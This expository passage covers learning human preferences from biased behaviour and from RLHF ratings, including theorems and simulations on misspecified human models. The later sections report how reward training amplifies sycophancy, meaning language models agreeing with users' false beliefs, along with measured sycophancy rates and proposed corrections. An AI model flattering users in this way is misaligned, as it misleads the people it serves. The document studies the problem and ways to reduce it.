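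The agreement doesn't extend to every false belief. Armstrong notes that some people want to keep certain beliefs, such as religious ones. Kazeev and Phan cite psychological research finding that people tend to overrate their abilities and prospects, and that this helps keep them motivated and well. Suppose the diner overrates her cooking and would rather not find out. Under a full-information standard, the designer should ask what she would want if she knew the truth. Armstrong's standard also gives some weight to her wish to keep the belief. Under the floor, the assistant may not confirm the belief, but it has some freedom over emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does when giving bad news.

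The diner isn't missing a fact about dessert, so information alone may not change her mind. Her preferences at noon and at nine conflict, and none of the standards can resolve the conflict until someone decides how much each preference counts. Asking for her consent doesn't avoid that decision, because the designer favours one preference by choosing when the assistant asks. If it asks at noon whether it should refuse her dessert at nine, she may well say yes, but she may well say no if it asks at nine.

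## Learning values from what people do

Suppose the designer decides that the diner's values are the total effect of a dessert on the diner, with tomorrow counting as much as tonight. The assistant still has to learn from the diner's choices whether that total is positive. To do this it must assume a planner, since her behaviour fits every reward function if any planner is allowed. Designers usually assume the Boltzmann rule. Real people don't follow this rule, but some departures from it do little harm, while others can reverse the assistant's answer.

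### A dessert that looks good only at night

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a simpler model of present bias than the hyperbolic curve. Dessert gives the diner 4 units of pleasure now but takes away 6 tomorrow, a net loss of 2. When she chooses, she gives anything that happens later half weight. Her choices are also noisy, with β = 1.

At nine in the evening, she weighs the full pleasure of dessert, 4, against half of the later tiredness, 6. Dessert looks better by 1, so she orders it on 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of evenings. At noon, the pleasure and the tiredness are both still ahead, so she counts each at half its value. Dessert then looks worse by 1, and she asks for it 27% of the time.

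A Boltzmann learner given only her evening choices inverts the formula, gets ln(0.73/0.27) = 1, and infers that dessert is better by 1. Data from more evenings won't correct this error. Checking the learner's predictions won't reveal it either, because the learner predicts that she orders dessert 73% of the time, and she does.

A learner that sees both times, and knows that later events count half, has two equations for the pleasure g and the cost c:

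$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}c = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(g - c) = -1$$

The solution is g = 4 and c = 6, a net loss of 2. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Choices the learner sees | Assumed weight of later events | Pleasure | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings only | 1 | not separable | not separable | +1 |
| Noons and evenings equally | 1 | not separable | not separable | 0 |
| Noons and evenings equally | 0.5 (correct) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
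| Noons and evenings equally | 0.6 | 5 | 6.7 | −1.7 |
| Noons and evenings equally | 0.9 | 20 | 21.1 | −1.1 |

A learner that allows for any present bias gets the sign right for this dessert, even if its weight is badly wrong. But an assistant also has to judge desserts it has never seen her choose. A lighter one with the same pleasure and 80% of the downside is worth 4 − 4.8, or −0.8. The learner that assumes a weight of 0.6 estimates −0.3 and still declines it, but the one that assumes 0.9 estimates +3.1 and orders it.

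### Writing the bias into the model

One remedy is to name the likely biases in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for present bias and false beliefs. Their simulated people use the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action a, taken in state s after a delay of d steps, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

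Here U(s, a) is what the action itself is worth, s′ is the state it leads to, and a′ is what the person expects to do next. A naive person expects to keep weighing outcomes as she does now, so she predicts a′ using the delay d + 1. A sophisticated person realises that the next choice will feel immediate when it comes, so she predicts a′ using a delay of zero.

Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. A learner that models all errors as random has to treat Alice's change of course and Beth's detour as random mistakes. Evans and colleagues' learner can infer from Alice's walk that she values the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by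 enough to resist them.

The method infers a person's preferences, beliefs, discount rate and the amount of noise in their choices together, so it can also allow for mistaken beliefs. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

In one test, the learner saw a person go to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A learner that did not account for present bias concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought she preferred the café. They take this as support for their model. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the result shows only that people were divided, and people can also be wrong about a stranger's preferences.

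People's judgements also depended on what they already knew. After seeing the walker choose the café on other days, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Other people, who lacked that background, more often suggested that the walker had false beliefs or simply liked one of the shops, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can lead an AI to infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributes her behaviour to present bias may conclude instead that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant trying to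 help her might then delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans. This required an assumption, so they supposed that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then separately tried adding the assumption that she plans nearly optimally and the assumption that the learner knows her rewards in some of the tasks.

The planner was a neural network with an approximate form of the Bellman recursion built into it. It took a map and a reward function and returned the probability of each move. When some rewards were known, the learner trained the network on those tasks until it reproduced the person's moves. It then froze the network and adjusted its estimates of the unknown rewards until the network reproduced the person's moves in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, it started from a near-optimal planner and adjusted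 the planner and rewards together. The demonstrators were simulated people on a grid. Some had present bias, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss far outweighed the gain, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to use both data and known biases for the foreseeable future.

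Their result was obtained with the planning networks of 2019. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* has since reported more success at prediction. But predicting well doesn't ensure that a learner has inferred the right reward, since the learner that observes only the diner's evenings also predicts well and gets the sign of the reward wrong. Tasks with known rewards would help more, if a designer can find any. A game with prizes is the obvious candidate, though the designer would have to assume that the diner plans dinners the same way she plans moves in the game.

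### Planners that save effort

Psychologists offer a way to narrow the range of planners without listing biases one by one. The hypothesis of resource rationality is that people choose as well as they can with limited time, attention and memory. If so, many biases are shortcuts that lead to fairly good decisions with little effort.

Suppose the diner who habitually orders from the top of the menu reads downwards, thinks an unread dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and needs 0.2 units of effort to read each dish. If the best dish so far is worth t, reading one more improves on it by (10 − t)²/20 on average. This gain equals the effort of reading when t is 8, so she orders the first dish worth at least 8. If each dish takes 1.25 units of effort to read, she orders the first one worth at least 5.

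When she orders the fourth dish, a learner that assumes this planner infers that the first three were worth less than 8 and the fourth was worth at least 8. It learns nothing about the dishes further down, whereas a Boltzmann learner that counts the whole menu as her options would treat them as rejected. The effort model also predicts that the habit should weaken on a short menu or when more is at stake, which a fixed bonus for the top position does not predict.

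This approach needs an independent estimate of how much she wants to avoid effort. If the learner can assume any amount for any situation, it can explain any choice as a sensible way to save effort. Some deviations also don't look like shortcuts. For example, she would save very little effort by believing that the sauce has no nuts. In simulations, researchers have mostly used the simplest version, in which a person looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

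### People who are still learning

People may also still be learning what they like. Someone choosing films may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, and a recommender that treats her early choices as settled preferences will make poor recommendations.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a simple proof that an observer who knows only that a person's average loss shrinks to zero can't learn how she ranks the options below her favourite. A woman who orders curry every night loses nothing whether curry is the only dish she likes or she likes every dish equally. She behaves the same way in both cases, so any estimate of her preferences will be far off in at least one of them. Her favourite is easier to learn. If dishes are worth between 0 and 1, an observer who always guesses that her last order is the best dish will lose at most 1 more than she does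 over the whole period.

The observer can learn more if she follows the Boltzmann rule and her own estimates of the dishes improve with experience. As before, he counts how often she has ordered each dish and takes logarithms. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as she orders more dinners. Suppose curry is worth 4 to her, risotto 3 and soup 0, with β = 1, and she spends her first 30 dinners trying all three equally. After 100 dinners, the logarithms of the expected counts for curry and soup differ by only 1.7. After 3,000 dinners, they differ by 3.8, close to the true difference of 4.

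An assistant would take a long time to learn correctly how much this diner likes soup. The guarantee is weakest for options that a person rarely chooses, and once she stops experimenting, she orders soup about once in 76 dinners. The assistant could discard the first 30 dinners, but it would have to know when she stopped experimenting.

### What a wrong model costs in simulation

With real people, nobody can check an inferred reward function against the true one. Chan and colleagues therefore chose the reward functions themselves, simulated people's behaviour using their altered versions of the Bellman update, and ran the inference on that behaviour.

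The experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner updated its probabilities exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or the assumed planner, not from a poor algorithm. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true rewards, so lower is better. Giving all 64 functions equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.2.

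When the person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, the learner could score worse than if it had skipped inference and kept its initial probabilities. In one grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward at the bottom because she can't see far enough to notice a larger one at the top. The Boltzmann learner assumes that she saw both, so it becomes confident in the false conclusion that the bottom reward can't be much smaller, whereas a learner that kept its initial probabilities would have stayed uncertain.

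Surprisingly, when the learner was given the person's exact bias and 30 steps of their behaviour, it could do better with an irrational person than with a perfectly rational one. This held for at least one setting of every type of irrationality except one. Optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control and Boltzmann noise.

Two dishes are enough to see how this can happen. A perfectly rational diner always orders curry over risotto, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann diner orders it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so her errors reveal how much better it is. Chan and colleagues measure the effect by the mutual information between the rewards θ and the behaviour d(θ):

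$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty about the rewards before it knows how the person behaves, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They prove that in some environments rational behaviour removes none of the uncertainty and Boltzmann behaviour removes all of it.

The exception was prospect bias, their model of loss aversion, which never beat rationality in the random environments. This is probably because a person with this bias acts exactly like a rational planner with transformed rewards. Her behaviour is therefore no more varied than a rational planner's, and because the transformation shrinks large amounts, different rewards are also harder to tell apart.

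The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four reward functions:

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

An even guess among four reward functions scores 1.39, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who looked seven steps ahead, who merged in much the same way whatever she wanted. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. (The similarity scores come from a separate inference method.)

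The learner often did better than it would have under the Boltzmann assumption when it modelled the right type of bias with the wrong strength, and it could do so even when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. To learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, however, it needed a precise model of the bias. The simulated people each had one bias and lived mostly in very small worlds. Real people have several biases at once, and the learner also has to work out which of them is affecting a person's choices.

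### When a better model guarantees better rewards

No designer will ever have a perfect model of the diner, so she needs to know whether she can infer nearly correct rewards from a nearly correct model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts someone with that person's rewards would act, which is zero when the two agree.

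According to the discouraging theorem, an accurate model of human behaviour is not enough by itself to ensure that the inferred reward is accurate. This holds for any environment with continuous actions, any finite record of choices, and any limit on the model's error, however strict. In each case, there is a possible person for whom the model's error stays within the limit in every state and each recorded action is the most likely one, yet the squared error in her inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

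The proof gives the person a bias that affects exactly the choices in the data. Suppose the diner chooses how spicy her food should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and the record contains one order, at 1. The learner concludes that she loves hot food. In fact she likes mild food, but is overwhelmingly drawn to a tiny range at the very top of the scale. Because the range is so small, the learner's model of how she chooses is almost exactly right overall. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because people's biases don't depend on which records a learner happens to have.

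The encouraging theorem excludes such people. It requires that a single reward function fits the data best and that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, a single-peaked shape whose curvature is at least some constant c. Then, averaged over the records she might produce,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

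where θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and π* and π̃ are the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for her true rewards. If the model's error halves, so does the limit on the error in the rewards.

Concavity seems a mild assumption, but it can fail in ordinary cases. It means, for example, that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, and a different move is best in between.

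A linear bound can also be too loose to use. For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the model assumes γ̃, they show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. One of their test environments has five moves, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person used 0.97 instead, the formula would allow a divergence of 500, before the theorem multiplies it by 2/c. The unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error can't exceed 9 anyway.

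The practical reassurance therefore has to come from their experiments. In three grid worlds with simulated short-sightedness or false beliefs, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the bias grew. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location, which the experimenters had set.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the learner's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position got steadily better, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. This is the best evidence here from human behaviour, but the learner had to infer only one number, and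 the imitation combined ten people's play instead of modelling one person.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how a person may depart from the assumed model before a learner with unlimited data infers the wrong rewards. They used two standards. Under the lenient one, the same behaviour must be best under the inferred rewards as under the true ones. Under the strict one, the ranking of every possible way of behaving must also be the same.

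| Assumed model | Departures that keep the best behaviour right | Departures that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any in which the best action is still the most likely one in every state, and no action has zero probability | A wrong β only |

The learner got the dessert wrong because the condition for getting the best behaviour right fails in the evening. Declining is the better action then, but the diner orders dessert 73% of the time, so the learner concludes that ordering is better. At noon she declines 73% of the time. A learner that saw only her noon choices would estimate −1 instead of −2 for the dessert and still decline it.

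A diner's habit of picking the first dish on the menu can change which dish the learner ranks higher, depending on how strongly she prefers one to the other. The habit shifts the learner's estimate by about 0.4 towards the first dish. If she prefers curry to risotto by 1, she still orders curry 65% of the time when risotto is listed first. The learner estimates the gap as 0.6 but still ranks curry higher. If she preferred curry by only 0.2, the learner would wrongly rank risotto higher.

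Both guarantees apply only to the environment where the learner watched her. Skalse and Abate show that even a correct model gives no guarantee once actions lead to different results, such as when a delivery service joins the restaurant. They also show that the exact guarantees fail if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about what her actions lead to, though they presumed that a small error in either would leave the rewards roughly right.

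Small errors in the learner's assumptions can lead it to infer a very wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. If the learner is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the reward function it infers can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. For any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour means that it can't be guaranteed to be any closer than the maximum distance of 1.

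### Why the results look opposed

Hong and colleagues conclude that more accurate models of human behaviour lead to more accurate inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Both conclusions hold for the cases each paper considers, and two small examples show how those cases differ.

Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90, while the diner's is really 0.91. She avoids a certain restaurant, as she would if going there were worth −5 to her. The learner could explain this equally well by a reward of −905 for visiting, followed by +1,000 one step later, because at 0.90 the total is −905 + 900, or −5. At 0.91 the total is −905 + 910, or +5, so she ought to go. Her behaviour gives the learner no reason to prefer the sensible explanation, so it may return the bizarre one. Large enough offsetting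 rewards will produce the same reversal however close the two discount factors are.

Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single best-fitting reward function and giving the learner only one or a few parameters to find. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit. They agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove the worst cases, as long as it doesn't also remove the true rewards. Letting the learner consider only modest rewards attached to dishes is one such restriction, and it seems safe for dinners.

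Suppose the diner is almost indifferent between two soups. At β = 1, she picks the first 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this reversal is the worst possible error, because the two rankings are opposite and the scale ignores the size of the difference between the soups. Hong and colleagues instead measure the squared distance between the parameters, which is tiny here.

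Squared distance and regret each miss something. Skalse and Abate point out that squared distance can be tiny between reward functions that recommend opposite behaviour, and huge between reward functions that agree about everything, such as a function and the same function multiplied by a thousand. Regret depends on which choices the assistant makes. A diner who gets the wrong soup loses only 0.01, so regret is small as long as the assistant serves her only soup. It may not stay small if the same estimate guides choices with more at stake.

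The simulations are consistent with both sets of theorems. Chan and colleagues averaged over ordinary random environments with a short list of possible rewards, so the learner's possible rewards never included anything like the payment of 1,000. The wrong models in their simulations failed because they described the person's behaviour very inaccurately.

The dessert is also a failure of that sort. For someone who really loses 2 by eating it, the Boltzmann rule predicts an order on 12% of evenings, but the actual figure is 73%. This modelling error is large, so the linear bound allows a large error in the inferred rewards too. The designer can't measure the modelling error, because she would need to know the true rewards to calculate the 12%, and the rule fits perfectly with the rewards that the learner infers.

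### Deviations that can pass as noise

Treating a deviation as noise means keeping the Boltzmann rule unchanged and letting β absorb the deviation. This is enough to find the best option if the deviation never makes a worse option the most common choice in the situations where the assistant observes people and acts. The designer needs more than this to recover how much better each option is, because a wrong β is the only error that leaves the whole ranking intact.

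| Deviation | Noise will do | Noise will not do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | She is about equally careful everywhere | She is careful at noon and careless at night |
| Order effects | The order of the options varies at random | The same dish always comes first |
| Saving effort | The learner counts only the options she looked at | It treats unread dishes as rejected |
| Still learning | The record is long, or omits her early choices | The record covers mostly her first visits |
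| Looking only a few steps ahead | The consequences arrive within those steps | A large reward or cost lies beyond them |
| Present bias | The options pay off at the same time | One option pays now and costs later |
| False beliefs | The belief is irrelevant to the choice | She thinks the sauce has no nuts |

Slips belong in the table because assuming a single β can cause harmful errors. Suppose β is 3 at noon and 0.5 in the evening, and the real difference in value between the diner's options is 1 at both times. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will estimate the difference as 3 at noon and 0.5 in the evening, so it will give up far too much in the evening to satisfy her at noon.

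Designers can turn some systematic deviations into noise by changing how they collect choices. If the menu lists pasta first on half the evenings and pizza first on the rest, the habit worth 0.4 cancels out and the learner correctly finds that she likes both equally. For curry and risotto, it would estimate a gap of 0.96 instead of the true 1. Shuffling doesn't help with present bias, because dessert always comes before the tiredness.

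A designer can check for deviations of this kind by fitting the Boltzmann rule separately under conditions that shouldn't affect what the diner values. If her errors were only noise, the estimates would differ only by chance. The dessert's estimated value is +1 from her evening choices and −1 from her noon choices, so something other than noise is affecting them, but the designer can't tell from these numbers which estimate to trust. The check would miss her false belief about the sauce, because she holds it both at noon and at nine.

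## Biased ratings in the training of language models

In RLHF, developers typically fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule, which treats any inconsistency in the raters' judgements as random error. Training a language model on a slightly wrong reward can change its behaviour almost completely, whereas an assistant that misjudges how much a diner likes curry by the same small amount may still order her the right dish.

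### How training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that he thinks it can. One answer flatters him by agreeing, and another explains that it can't. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other.

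If the penalty for straying from the starting model has weight w, the ideal result of training on this reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/w}$$

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the learned reward. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by e raised to the power of their reward gap divided by w. At w = 1 the multiplier is 1.5, so a model that started at even odds would flatter the user 60% of the time, just as often as the raters preferred. At w = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model now flatters him 98% of the time, although four ratings in ten favoured the correction.

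Random error affects training differently from bias. Suppose careful raters prefer the correction to the flattering answer 80% of the time, but half of the ratings come from careless raters. The careless raters might choose at random, or they might always pick the flattering answer.

| Ratings | Share favouring flattery | Learned gap in favour of flattery | Odds of flattery after training at w = 0.1, from even odds |
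|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 20% | −1.39 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Half careful, half coin tosses | 35% | −0.62 | 1 to 490 |
| Half careful, half automatic votes for flattery | 60% | +0.41 | 58 to 1 |

Ratings decided by coin toss pull the share towards 50%, which shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. Automatic votes reverse it once they make up more than 37.5% of the ratings. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, as with the diner's habit of picking the first dish.

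### When sycophancy grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. To find out when training increases it, Shapira and colleagues take prompts that contain a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. If training is light enough, sycophancy rises when

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{agrees}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{corrects}\,]$$

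with both averages taken over the answers that the starting model would give. The difference between the two sides is the mean reward gap. If the Bradley-Terry rule can reproduce the raters' preferences, this gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one.

Shapira and colleagues prove that answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward relative to the correction, measured in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1. Very light training would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

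The effect of stronger training depends on the average of $e^{r/w}$ in each group, which gives far more weight to the highest-scoring answers. At w = 0.1, training nearly eliminates the grovelling answers and multiplies the odds of the pleasant ones by 58. A model that was equally likely to agree or correct before training would end up 52 times as likely to agree as to correct, and a developer who checks only the average reward would miss this change.

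The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. Multiplying the odds of agreement by 58 raises the rate from 1% to 37%, but from 0.01% to only about 0.6%. Training therefore has little effect on a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks.

If raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry rule, for instance because they are cyclic, the raters' bias towards agreement has to outweigh the error in the fit. Suppose all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average. Agreeing answers are then guaranteed a higher average reward if the average log-odds of raters preferring them are above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. A steady 60% preference for agreeing answers is enough, since its log-odds are about 0.41.

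Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

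They then had a different language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF training than before.

These experiments don't isolate agreement completely. The two sets of instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. The public reward models they tested are often smaller than the ones companies use. Their theory also assumes unlimited ratings and training that reaches the ideal policy.

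Raters may favour agreement with the user because they find it more supportive, even when they know it is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when users rate answers to their own questions. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone else compare the answers.

### Flattery and length in older and current models

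The early evidence on sycophancy came from models that are now out of date. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size and with RLHF. In 2024 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its models had become more sycophantic because training gave too much weight to short-term user approval.

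Length can bias ratings in the same way. If raters take length as a sign of effort and pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the learned gap is only 0.2. At w = 0.1, a model that began at even odds would give the longer answer 88% of the time. In 2024 Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan lowered β for comparisons that seemed difficult, based on signals such as how long the rater took. They tested whether reward models then responded more to facts and less to length.

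Current models are still sycophantic, though the measured rate depends heavily on the test. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models in multi-turn conversations. Under an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 did best in the sycophancy scenarios, with a failure rate of 26.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, with 64.4%. Five models had failure rates of about 50% or higher. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) finds much lower rates for closed models, with all eight tested at or below 17.5% and the Gemini family averaging 11%. The open Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families average between 30% and 40%.

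More capable models were less sycophantic in the second test, which also contradicts the earlier finding about size. Sycophancy rates were highest on education, at 39%, and lowest on the environment, at 7%. The paper's speculative explanation is that models are less sycophantic where most people share a norm.

None of these rates shows that ratings cause sycophancy, and the cause remains in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks how often models show several kinds of sycophancy at different stages of training, including abandoning a correct answer under pressure and echoing a user's opinions.

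### Taking the bias out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the penalty is

$$c = w \,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,e^{r/w} \mid \text{agrees}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,e^{r/w} \mid \text{corrects}\,]}$$

or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example it comes to 0.41, which exactly cancels the learned gap. They prove that of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced.

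They haven't tested the correction, although Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar signal. The correction requires a detector that recognises when an answer agrees with the user's belief, which is difficult when the answer endorses the belief only by what it leaves out. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. Somebody also has to know which beliefs are false. Even with a perfect detector, the correction would only return the model to its original level of sycophancy, so a model that started out flattering the user half the time would still do so.

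Agreement is sometimes the right response, so developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. When *FIGS* told eight models to put accuracy first, they became less sycophantic, but seven became significantly more likely to respond too coldly.

Horter and colleagues change how much each rating counts. A language model acts as the judge. It estimates the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the method gives the comparison its own rationality parameter:

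$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. In effect, the method discards comparisons whose D is well above θ.

Suppose three raters give the biased answer to the Linda problem and one gives the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the biased answer. If the judge assigns D = 0.6 to the three biased choices and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the best-fitting gap is 5.6 in favour of the correct answer. If the judge reverses these values, the method makes the error worse.

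Horter and colleagues simulated the raters by taking questions with known answers and labelling the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. On the larger set of about 29,000 questions, the judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The language model they trained answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, it still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

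On the smaller set of 205 questions, the researchers tried judging how likely each question was to provoke a bias, without looking at the rater's answer. Accuracy stayed at 9.4% because this method also discards ratings from people who got a tricky question right.

The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did no further damage, but a model that is already wrong 98% of the time has little room to get worse. They also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where these were consistently backwards.

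They acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, where the biased answer breaks a rule of probability. But their examples of how ratings go wrong also include loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting, which no experiment can show to be mistakes.

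### Disagreement that looks like error

Many people contribute to the ratings, but the reward model usually has no data on who rated what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her instructions or a passing error.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose four customers in five come from high-income families and would rather see something else. The reward model then scores the grant information ln 4 lower than the alternative. One student who liked the information less but often changed her mind would produce the same ratings,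 and the chatbot would be right to leave it out for her.

Leaving the information out may be wrong for the real customers. If each high-income student loses 1 unit of value in wasted time and each low-income student gains 20, mentioning the information is worth 3.2 units on average. But at w = 0.1, training multiplies the odds against mentioning it by about a million.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer picked at random, regardless of how strongly people feel.

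One of the paper's simulations shows how much difference this can make. Each option has a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their number to everybody, while options from 0.8 upwards are worth twice their number half the time and nothing the other half. Option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average. It wins 90% of its comparisons when it is worth 1.8 and about 10% when it is worth nothing, so its Borda count is 0.5. Option 0.4 has the same Borda count, so the reward model scores the two equally even though option 0.9 is better on average.

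The split in this simulation could come from two groups of people or from one group that finds the top options hard to judge. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport their preferences to change the result.

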